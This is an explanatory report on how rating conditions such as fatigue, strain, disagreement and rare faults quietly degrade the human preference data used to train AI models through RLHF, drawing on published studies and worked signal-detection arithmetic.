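# Conditions that quietly degrade human feedback on AI outputs

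## How human judgments become a training signal

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgments of a model's outputs, which developers use to train or test the model. The people who give this feedback, called raters, may be contract workers, specialists, or ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button. The most common form is the comparison, in which a rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers turn large numbers of comparisons into a training signal through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that raters would prefer.

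RLHF works only as well as raters' choices track the quality of the outputs, and quality is never the only influence on a choice. The hour of the shift, a timer on the page and the layout of the screen can all sway a rater. Here, a rating condition is any circumstance of the judgment other than the quality of the output. Bad rating conditions rarely stop raters from working, so the choices made under them still enter the data.

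### From one choice to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the process in unusual detail. The team at OpenAI wanted a model that writes short summaries of Reddit posts. In one example post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first real date, a trip to the beach. One model's summary mentions that he met the girl a few days ago and asks what to bring, while another's mentions that this is his first ever date, that he will cycle there and that he is nervous. Neither summary is plainly wrong, so a rater choosing between them would have to decide which details matter.

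Raters on the project first read the two summaries without seeing the original post and wrote down what they thought each one meant. Then they compared the summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. For training, the developers kept only which summary each rater preferred.

The choice then helps to train a reward model, a model that gives any output a score. Nobody tells the reward model what the right score is. Developers adjust it until the differences between its scores fit the raters' choices, using a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

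P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, and the predicted chance that a rater picks A depends only on the gap between them. Equal scores give 50%. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%.

Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's actual choice. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to one minus that probability, which is 0.27 if the rater picked A and 0.73 if the rater picked B. A choice that contradicts the current scores therefore changes them nearly three times as much as a choice that confirms them. The calculation is the same whether the rater had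 a good reason for picking B or misread the summary.

Raters take no part in the last step. The model under training writes outputs for new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model, equal to 0.05 times the logarithm of how many times more probable the output had become. An output that has become twenty times as likely loses about 0.15 points. They wanted the model's outputs to stay similar to the text that raters had compared to train the reward model, because the reward model's scores are less reliable on other kinds of text.

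The same method produced InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions of all kinds. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and showed them four to nine outputs at a time to rank, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt. After this training, a model with 1.3 billion parameters produced outputs that raters preferred to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters (175 billion). Ouyang and colleagues note that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. Because so few people's judgments have such a large effect, training can also amplify their mistakes.

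A further limit is that the chosen output is only better than the alternative on the screen, as Nathan Lambert, who writes a textbook on RLHF, notes in *Preference Data*. In some comparisons both outputs are wrong, so even a perfectly careful rater can end up rewarding a mistake.

### What human judgment is used for in 2026

Human raters now supply one training signal among several. Programs can check whether code runs or a mathematical answer is correct, and developers use the results directly as rewards. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says preferences come in where there is no right answer to check against, such as when judging which poem is better or which explanation is clearer. AI models also do a lot of grading. In the October 2026 model report on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes a test of political even-handedness in which one Claude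 model grades another's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data used to train the latest models comes from humans and how much from AI.

There is good evidence, though, that people are still involved in the process. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) lists three jobs for crowd workers: choosing between outputs, evaluating safety and attacking the model to find weaknesses. According to leaked documents that Cox (2026) describes in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what each user seems to want, and then rate and critique a set of replies. Under the instructions, replies should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". Of these qualities, only accuracy lends itself to a mechanical check.

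Users also provide feedback, mostly without thinking of it as rating. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, alongside signals for correctness, safety and other qualities. Anthropic says the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include data from users' feedback and bug reports.

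Demand has also moved towards professionals. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, people with a second job in the evenings and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the better-paid workers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes one such worker under the pseudonym Katya. She worked through Mercor, a company that says it has about 30,000 professionals on its platform each week. On one project she wrote ideal answers to sample questions and listed in detail what made each answer ideal. On another she judged chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

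Lists of that kind, known as rubrics, let an AI grader score work that no program can check, but the process still relies on preference judgments. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one AI model writes the rubric, another applies it, and both learn from comparisons with recorded winners. Where people chose those winners, a systematic mistake in their choices could pass into the rubrics and then into the scores of all work graded with them.

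### How often raters agree

Careful raters often disagree. In a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues, raters agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data, where chance would have given 50%. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other on only 73%. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the contractors who produced their training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had taken no screening test.

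Agreement rates from different studies are hard to compare, because they fall as the number of possible answers grows. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, let raters answer that neither output was better. They found strict agreement of 59%, or 81% when they counted "no preference" as compatible with either choice. Weighted kappa, which penalises opposite choices more than near misses, was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, offered four labels. All three raters chose the same label on 39% of items, two of the three agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. An average pair of raters therefore agreed on about 57% of items, against 25% by chance.

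Agreement also depends heavily on how close the two outputs are. Stiennon and colleagues saw it range from about 65% for their least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), raters comparing image captions agreed 95% of the time, largely because one caption was often far better than the other. As models improve and their outputs become more alike, agreement will probably fall even if the raters are just as good.

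None of these numbers measures correctness. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that two raters each find it independently with probability p. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 73% is therefore equally consistent with raters who are right 84% of the time and raters who are right 16% of the time. The second case is unlikely for a whole dataset, but less so for a kind of item that fools nearly everyone.

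AI graders can agree with one another more often than they agree with people. On a rating scale for language tasks, *M-GATE* (2026) found that pairs of AI graders gave exactly the same score 57–61% of the time, and pairs of human raters 46–53%. One of the human raters matched each of the three AI graders on only 37–42% of items, less often than that rater matched either of the other two humans. The AI graders shared a standard, but their agreement doesn't show whether it was the right one.

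### Random error and shared error

Mistakes are more likely to do lasting harm when many raters err in the same direction. Averaging judgments tends to cancel random errors, which differ from rater to rater, but it keeps shared ones.

If seven raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right about 87% of the time. That figure is the sum of the chances that exactly four, five, six or seven raters are right (0.227 + 0.318 + 0.247 + 0.082). But suppose something about the item, such as a fluent but false answer, draws raters towards the wrong output, so that each is right only 40% of the time. The majority is then right only about 29% of the time, which is worse than asking one rater. Adding more such raters lowers the accuracy further, to about 2% with 101 raters.

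Real raters fall somewhere between these cases. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Three fully independent raters, each right 72% of the time, should reach about 81%. Part of the shortfall must come from the researchers' own judgments, which were not fully reliable, and part from comparisons that were hard for everyone. Errors shared among the raters would have the same effect, and we can't separate them from the other causes using these figures alone.

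Developers often skip the vote. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, so they could cover more comparisons with the same effort. They relied on the reward model to average the labels, since it fits one set of scores to tens of thousands of choices. The effect depends on the kind of error. If 90% of careful raters would prefer output A to a longer output B, the best-fitting score gap under the Bradley–Terry formula is 2.2 in A's favour. If half of the raters start to choose at random, A's share drops to 70% and the gap shrinks to 0.85, but A stays ahead. If the same half always choose the longer output instead, A's share drops to 45% and the gap becomes −0.2. The reward model then scores B higher, and so will every later step that relies on it.

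This is why more data can largely make up for random error. Stiennon and colleagues found that including low-confidence labels was better than leaving them out, and that dropping the raters who agreed least with the others did not help. But more data of the same kind does not remove errors that raters share, and most of the conditions that matter for AI training could bias many raters in the same direction at once.

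### Disagreement that is not error

The arithmetic above assumed that each comparison has one right answer, but many have none or several. If one rater prefers a brief reply to a question about grief and another prefers a warm one, neither has made a mistake. Lambert raises the question, for the whole field, of whether disagreement is "noise or signal."

A workable test of whether conditions degraded a judgment is to ask if the rater would take it back after a rest, with enough time and the relevant facts. A choice the rater would stand by is a preference, however unusual. The test is hard to apply because people's preferences also shift with context, but it keeps a developer from treating every minority opinion as a fault. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), who argue that pooling preference data favours majority opinion and ignores minority preferences. If they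 are right, a vote that removes random error can also remove legitimate dissent.

Poems are likely to draw more legitimate disagreement than points of law, because taste plays a larger part in judging them, but disagreement also depends on the format in which people judge. Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students judge the same 720 items twice, once by scoring each output alone and once by comparing the pair. Only about a quarter of the items that caused sharp disagreement in one format did so in the other. The instructions deliberately left "quality" open to personal interpretation, which must have raised disagreement overall but doesn't easily explain why the disputed items changed with the format.

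### Why the damage is quiet

A stored comparison holds a prompt, two outputs and a choice. It looks the same whether the rater spent ten minutes checking both outputs or glanced at the first line of each. It may also look the same when no person judged the outputs. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that people hired to train OpenAI's models had cheated by using AI to do the work.

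Agreement rates, the usual check on label quality, give only weak warning that feedback has degraded. If raters agree 73% of the time and one label in five becomes a coin flip, agreement falls to about 65%. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rate on their hardest comparisons, so a developer could easily blame the drop on a difficult batch. Shared errors can even raise agreement. If tired raters all begin to pick the longer output, they will agree more often than they did when they were reading carefully.

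## Fatigue and strain over long rating work

It is hard to establish whether raters get worse as they tire. Psychologists have studied tired observers since the 1940s, and online platforms have records of people doing small tasks for months, but the studies disagree, and very little of this work involved AI outputs. Most of what follows therefore applies to AI feedback only by inference.

### Mackworth's clock

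*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. In his best-known experiment, published in 1948, people watched a clock hand for about two hours. The hand moved in equal steps but occasionally jumped two steps at once, and they pressed a button at each double jump.

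Psychologists call the fall in detection over time on a monitoring task the vigilance decrement. Participants missed more of the signals they were watching for as time went on, and Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, note that the decline was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

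Researchers still disagree about why observers miss more signals over time. Observers may lose sensitivity, so that a double jump of the clock hand looks more like a single one, or they may stay as sensitive but raise their criterion, the amount of evidence they want before they press the button. Experiments published in 1963 had already found evidence for both. Observers can also stop paying attention for a while, which is hard to distinguish from the other two in the data. The cause matters for feedback on AI because a rater with a raised criterion still notices a doubtful sentence but lets it pass, while a rater whose mind has wandered doesn't notice it at all.

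Searching page after page of good text for a false statement is somewhat like watching a clock, especially if false statements are rare. There is little resemblance when raters compare two outputs, since every item calls for an answer.

### When the task needs thought

Checking an argument relies more on reasoning than on eyesight, and the decline in detection over time is much less dependable on such tasks. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley call the results "wildly inconsistent" in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. In a 1984 experiment, people watched pairs of digits for a target. Detection fell over time when the target was any pair whose digits differed by no more than one, but rose when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. Other researchers failed to reproduce the rise.

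Gyles and colleagues suspect that some of these tasks did not measure what they seemed to. One asked people to spot lowercase letters among capitals, and performance declined more when the letters appeared in peripheral vision or among distractors, so vision may have limited performance. In other tasks, anyone paying attention would know the answer. A person who reads 3 and 4 knows that they differ by one, so errors there probably come from lapses in attention or slips of the finger, which the standard formulas can wrongly count as lost sensitivity.

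Their own preregistered test avoided both problems. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether they came from normal network traffic (averaging 490) or an attack (averaging 510). Attention lapsed on an estimated 5% of trials in the first four minutes of a 12-minute session and 7% in the last four. But the 180 people in the analysis also became better at judging the average, and their detection rate fell by only about one percentage point, which is compatible with no change. Twelve minutes is much shorter than a working shift, but the experiment shows that practice can hide a growing number of lapses.

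### Three field studies

Records of real online work cover much longer periods. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) followed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. *Dynamics of Content Quality in Collaborative Knowledge Production* (Ferrara, Alipourfard and colleagues, 2017) analysed answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) used labels that paid judges produced for Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

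| Study | Work | Data | Period compared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hata and colleagues | Describing images, writing questions and answers about them, checking those answers | About nine million annotations; accuracy figures cover workers with at least 100 tasks (657, 128 and 177 people) | A worker's first tasks against the last, over 3 to 9 months | Accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6%, from 88.4% to 87.5% and from 88.1% to 89.0% |
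| Ferrara and colleagues | Writing answers, unpaid | Millions of answers, 2008–2014 | One session, which ends at a gap of over 100 minutes | In four-answer sessions, askers accepted about 36% of first answers and under 33.5% of last ones |
| Thomas and colleagues | Scoring web pages for a search query | Hundreds of millions of labels in the whole paper, roughly 300,000 to 600,000 in the fatigue analysis | One session, which ends at a gap of over an hour | Scores rose by 1.09 points an hour on a 100-point scale |

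Only the Mechanical Turk figures come close to measuring correctness. For the descriptions and the question-answer pairs, accuracy meant the share that a majority of other workers judged true, and the majority's judgments matched the researchers' own checks 98.2% of the time. On Stack Exchange, an answer can lose because someone else wrote a better one, although later answers were also about 20% shorter. The Bing pages had no known correct score, so a rise in scores alone does not prove that anyone was wrong.

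Thomas and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to fatigue because successive scores also became more alike and judges spent less time on each label. The judges were trained and audited, and they were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. On this reading, a tired judge finds it easier to assume that a page is adequate than to check. The layout may also have contributed, if the buttons for good scores were easier to click. The rise of 1.09 points per hour worked is small, equivalent to one label in 23 moving up a step on the five-label scale, where each step is worth 25 points. But rival versions of the search engine usually differ by only a few points.

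Such leniency would mostly cancel out in a comparison, since both outputs would benefit. A tired rater making comparisons needs some other shortcut, such as judging by length or the opening lines. Raters would make the same errors only if they took the same shortcut, and we can't tell from the Bing data whether they would.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict disappears when changes within a session are separated from changes over a career. Hata and colleagues compared early work with late work over weeks or months. Both periods include times when workers were fresh and times when they were tired, so the comparison would miss a decline that a night's sleep reverses. Ferrara and colleagues found in a single dataset that answers got worse within a session but better over a user's years on the site. Experienced users wrote better answers than novices throughout, but their answers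 declined about as much within a session.

To test whether the decline depended on sessions, the researchers shuffled the gaps between each user's answers while keeping the answers in order. The decline disappeared, so slower trends alone don't explain it. Fatigue might still not be the cause, because people who start with the question they know best would show the same pattern without tiring.

Agreement between annotators can also fall over a long project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of some 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement (kappa, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, about two months later. Two of the students also gave the same label in longer and longer runs, which suggests they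 were paying less attention. However, the late batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students spread them over more days. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. With only three students and a changing timetable, we can't tell how much fatigue contributed to the decline.

Another possible explanation is that tiredness harms work on hard tasks but not on simple ones. The Mechanical Turk workers needed only about four seconds to check each answer, while Stack Exchange users have to compose theirs. Rating two long AI outputs is closer to composing an answer. The best evidence against this idea comes from *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), a study of nurses taking calls on a Swedish medical advice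 line. It compared nurses well into a morning shift with colleagues who had just begun the afternoon shift and were taking calls at the same time. It also compared calls before and after breaks. If tired nurses thought less, they should have given their usual urgency rating more often or chosen a more urgent one to be safe. They did neither, and in every main test the data favoured "no difference" by more than 22 to 1.

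An earlier and much smaller study of Scottish nurses, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), had suggested the opposite. Andersson and colleagues object that most research on decision fatigue looks for patterns in old records without fixing the test in advance, so almost any drift can be read as fatigue. The same objection applies to the Stack Exchange and Bing results. But the Swedish tests looked for a shift in a particular direction, so they might have missed nurses who made more scattered mistakes. Talking to a patient by phone probably also holds attention better than reading a page of text.

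Research on work much closer to AI rating found a different result. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 people scoring recorded answers from the TOEFL English test under four shift patterns. Of the about 14,000 recordings, 5,446 already had "true" scores, so accuracy could be measured directly. Accuracy was high overall, but raters on shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, more consistent and more productive. The best pattern was a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions. This study deserves more weight here than the millions of image labels because its raters judged long, open-ended answers against a standard. It suggests that performance declines modestly over long shifts.

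Tired workers may also leave. Mechanical Turk workers can stop whenever they like, and those who stop when they tire never produce tired labels. Hata and colleagues offer this as one reason for the stable accuracy they saw. A separate experiment of theirs shows how readily workers quit. They told some workers that they needed to score 96% on hidden checks and showed them their running score. Of these 267 workers, 200 stopped once they fell below 96%. Average accuracy hardly differed between this group and workers who needed only 70%. The workers left because of rejection, not fatigue, so the experiment supports the explanation only indirectly. Contractors with a fixed shift can't leave when they tire, so their accuracy may be less stable than that of the crowd workers.

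Stable accuracy can also hide falling effort. Over a worker's time on the image-description task, the share of word pairs that did not repeat earlier ones fell from 82.4% to 78.4%. About 7% of workers ended up satisficing, or giving an answer that will pass instead of working out the best one. They wrote stock phrases that were true of almost any image, and the majority vote counted those as correct.

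### What breaks change

Breaks are the obvious remedy, and laboratory results support them for monitoring tasks. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced missed signals and the slowing of responses.

The evidence is thinner for online work. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) gave Mechanical Turk workers at least an hour's worth of tasks and interrupted some of them with a comic or a small gambling game. The study used three tasks, with 30 workers in each of three conditions, and mainly measured how long people stayed. On a task rating Wikipedia articles, the fitted effects imply that workers did about three times as much with the game, and four and a half times as much with the comic, as without breaks. When workers had to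 decide whether two database entries described the same thing, only the comic helped. On a rapid image task, the game made workers leave sooner, and they did less than half as much.

Accuracy and speed did not change significantly in the experiment. It showed that breaks can keep people working, but not that they judge better afterwards. That finding is often relevant to employers but awkward for data quality. If quitting protects a dataset from tired labels, a break that entertains workers without resting them could even make the data worse.

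### Fatigue in comparisons of AI outputs

No published controlled study appears to have varied how long raters work and measured the effect on their comparisons of AI outputs. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, comes nearest. Fifteen annotators, five per group, judged pairs of outputs using a plain choice, a five-point scale, or sliders for support and opposition. Du reports that quality declined by 0.08 an hour with the plain choice, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the sliders. These figures are too weak to build on because Du does not define the quality measure or give a margin of error, and with such small groups a single careless annotator could account for the gap. Du also did not assign annotators to sessions of different lengths.

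Other researchers have designed their studies to limit fatigue. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant rated 620 AI answers over several weeks and was told to rate no more than 60 per session and to rest between sessions. *SIPO* (2025), which concerns image-generating models, let annotators pause whenever they liked during 200 comparisons and shuffled the order. Neither study measured whether judgments got worse. Shuffling spreads tired judgments evenly, so that no model in a ranking is affected more than another, but it doesn't make the judgments better, as rest is meant to. It is therefore only a partial solution when the same labels are used for training.

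### Whether distress changes what raters reward

Fatigue might make raters less careful. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain could also change which replies raters prefer. Some raters read about abuse, violence or self-harm in the prompts they judge. Others may have moved from safety labelling, where such material is routine, and still be affected by it. The paper's hypothesis is that people under sustained distress favour replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, and stay with the emotion for a long time before offering advice.

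Collecting more labels would not average out a shift toward warmer replies among distressed raters. If a fraction f of judgments come from these raters, and distress raises their chance of choosing the warmer reply by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. For example, if f were 20% and δ were 15 percentage points, the overall chance would rise by 3 points. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured either quantity.

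The proposal includes five predictions. Only one is directly about raters, whose preference for unconditional validation would grow with their total exposure to distressing content. The other four are about the trained models. The emotional style would be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions. Models whose raters worked under different conditions would differ most on emotional prompts. Affected models would validate users much more than they redirect them to advice or help, and when a user hints at suicide, they would engage supportively more often than they give a formulaic refusal.

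These last four are weak tests of the cause. A company that wants its model to comfort the bereaved and answer tax questions plainly would get much the same pattern even if its raters were content. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list deliberate design among the rival explanations, and they accept that only rater-level data or a controlled experiment could decide between them. They have no direct evidence from preference rating, as the documented strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since a distressed rater might just as easily lose patience with effusive replies.

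The Bing labels show that scores vary with the rater's circumstances. Judges scored pages almost 2 points above average at two in the afternoon and well below average between two and six in the morning, and the pattern held after Thomas and colleagues allowed for different people working at different hours. They suggest mood as one cause. But scores rose over a long session, so tiredness evidently doesn't always push ratings in the same direction. The judging didn't involve distress or a choice between two replies.

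Companies that keep rater identities and timestamps could test the idea on data they already have. The idea would lose support if preferences stayed stable after analysts controlled for changes in topic, model version and instructions, or if individual raters showed no drift within a session.

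## Missing faults when most outputs are good

Even a rested rater may let a doubtful sentence pass if nearly every output so far has been fine. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

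Serious faults in AI text can be rare. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) estimates that 2.9% of 46,479 AI translations from Pali contained a major error, based on labels from a panel of language models.

### How rarity raises the threshold

Signal detection theory quantifies two of the explanations for missed signals on Mackworth's clock: low sensitivity and a high criterion, or decision threshold. In the standard model, each output arouses some suspicion, and the rater reports a fault if that suspicion exceeds the threshold. Suspicion follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered on 0 for good outputs and on d′ (pronounced "d prime") for faulty ones. A larger d′ means the curves overlap less, so the rater is better at telling faulty outputs from good ones.

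Researchers estimate d′ from H, the share of faulty items that the rater reports, and F, the share of good items that the rater wrongly reports as faulty.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Because d′ depends on both rates, a rater who reports more faults in good and bad outputs alike doesn't gain sensitivity.

A rater who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report a fault whenever a fault is more likely than not. If p is the share of outputs that are faulty, this means reporting when

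likelihood ratio > (1 − p) / p

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a faulty output would arouse a given level of suspicion than a good one would. It has to exceed 1 when half of the outputs are faulty, and 9 when 10% are. In the bell-curve model, the threshold is therefore d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′, where p is the share of outputs that are faulty. For a rater with a d′ of 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 2.21 as p falls from 50% to 10%. The table gives the results for this rater.

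| Faulty outputs (p) | Faults missed | Good outputs flagged | Mistakes per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 23% | 227 |
| 20% | 57% | 5% | 151 |
| 10% | 76% | 1.3% | 88 |
| 2% | 97% | 0.04% | 20 |

The rater is equally skilled in every row and makes fewer mistakes as faults become rarer, but misses a larger share of the faults. Keeping the old threshold at p = 10% would catch 77 of every 100 faults instead of 24. It would also raise false alarms from 12 to 204 per 1,000 outputs, so the rater would be wrong far more often. At p = 2%, the most accurate strategy is hardly more accurate than approving everything unread.

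Developers usually want something other than the highest share of right answers. If a missed fault is nine times as bad for a developer as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio needed at p = 10% drops from 9 to 1, and the best threshold is the one for p = 50%. A rater whose employer only checks the share of right answers has no reason to use that threshold. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a related finding from Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's research on contracts, that motivating people to check AI systems becomes harder and more expensive as the systems fail less often.

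A lower threshold also gives people more flags to check. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of automatic tools that look for invented citations, assumes that about 2% of citations are false. At that rate, the best tools raise 6 to 10 flags for every false citation they catch, and the most aggressive raise more than 35. Sending riskier outputs to raters first helps only a little. In the Pali translations, the fifth that looked riskiest held an estimated 40% of the major errors, which doubles p to about 5.8%. The rater in the table would still miss 87% of the errors in that batch.

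### What raters know about the rate

Experiments on image search support the theory's main claim. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size, because smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

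Raters can respond to the rarity of faults only if they can notice it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 people with medical experience to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% without warning. Participants who learned after each image whether they were right raised their threshold for calling a cell a blast cell, experts less so than novices. When the same people worked without this feedback, their thresholds did not change significantly.

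The higher threshold also persisted after the feedback ended. Novices who had just finished the round with feedback still had a high threshold after 120 images of the next round, even though half of the cells were blast cells again. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found a similar carry-over. A rater of AI outputs who trains on a batch with few faults may therefore stay lenient on later batches with many.

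Without feedback, rarity can instead make people stricter about borderline cases. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, had people read 240 research proposals and decide whether to allow each study. After 96 proposals, unethical ones became rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ambiguous ones than before. In a version with coloured dots, neither telling people to be consistent nor paying them for consistency stopped the shift. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* describes a related context effect, in which the relevance of the first 20 documents influenced the scores people gave the next 28.

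Whether raters become stricter or more lenient as a model improves probably depends on the kind of fault as well as on feedback. Raters who look for condescension, which has no clear boundary, might become stricter. Raters who look for false dates and often learn that "no fault" was the right answer might become more lenient. Lyu and colleagues note that the shift toward strictness is weaker and less consistent across experiments than the shift toward leniency.

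### Why more raters may not help

Collecting several judgments per item is a common defence against mistakes, but raters working on the same stream of outputs all have the same reason to raise their thresholds. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied the consequences using blast-cell judgments from two earlier experiments with 96 students. In the main part, the experimenters gave students no feedback but told them what share of each block would be blast cells.

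When 10% of the images showed blast cells, the average student missed 51.1% of those cells. The researchers then took the majority vote of one, three, five or seven randomly chosen judgments of each image. Using more judgments increased the misses, as expected when individuals are wrong about blast cells more often than right.

With seven independent raters, though, misses would rise only slightly, from 51.1% to about 52%. The greater problem is that the developer would pay for seven judgments and find no more blast cells than with one. Voting did reduce misses at 25% prevalence, where individuals were right more than half the time.

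### Changing the mix of gold items

Many labelling companies mix in gold items, whose right answers they already know, to train and score raters. In a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images, Epping and colleagues tested whether the mix of gold items could change raters' thresholds. Two of the six authors work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

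The 290 participants saw gold items on a third of trials and learned the right answer after each one. They got no feedback on the remaining images, which were the ones that needed labels. Blast cells made up 20% of these images. The researchers varied whether blast cells made up 20% or 50% of the gold items, and whether participants gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability on a slider.

When 20% of the gold items were blast cells, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blast cells in the images that needed labels and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the other cells. When 50% were, they missed fewer blast cells and wrongly flagged more of the others, so the two error rates were much closer. The images that needed labels were the same in both conditions, so the gold items must have caused the change.

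Incentives may explain much of it. Prizes depended only on performance on gold items, which were mixed in with the rest. If half of the gold items are blast cells, the winning threshold is the one for p = 50%, whatever the other images contain. A company that pays raters by their accuracy on gold items could therefore be setting the raters' threshold unintentionally.

Older research gives reason for caution about this remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect, including slowing people's answers and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, but the bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having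 two people screen each case.

### Probability answers and recalibration

A yes or no hides how close a rater came to the other answer, while a probability preserves it. With 20% blast cells among the gold items, averages of nine slider answers missed far fewer blast cells than nine yes/no votes, which missed 28%. Epping and colleagues then corrected the slider answers with a formula:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(q / (1 − q)) + β

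Here q is the stated probability and f is the corrected probability. Raising β moves every answer up, and raising α pushes answers away from the middle. The researchers chose the α and β that best fitted the known answers to the gold items. They first corrected each participant's answers separately, then averaged nine corrected answers per image and corrected the averages.

When 20% of the gold items were blast cells, correcting only the individuals' judgments raised their miss rate to 58%, and averages of nine still missed about 55%. After the second correction, the averages missed about 9% of blast cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of other cells.

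Epping and colleagues attribute the first result to overcorrection and to the small number of gold items each person saw. Signal detection theory suggests a simpler reason. The participants' yes/no error rates imply a d′ of about 1.5, and the table above gives a 57% miss rate for such a rater when p is 20%. A well-calibrated rater who is unsure about a rare event will seldom give it more than a 50% chance, so a 50% cut-off turns many real blast cells into misses. On this reading, the correction worked as it should, but it improved raters' overall accuracy without making them better at finding blast cells.

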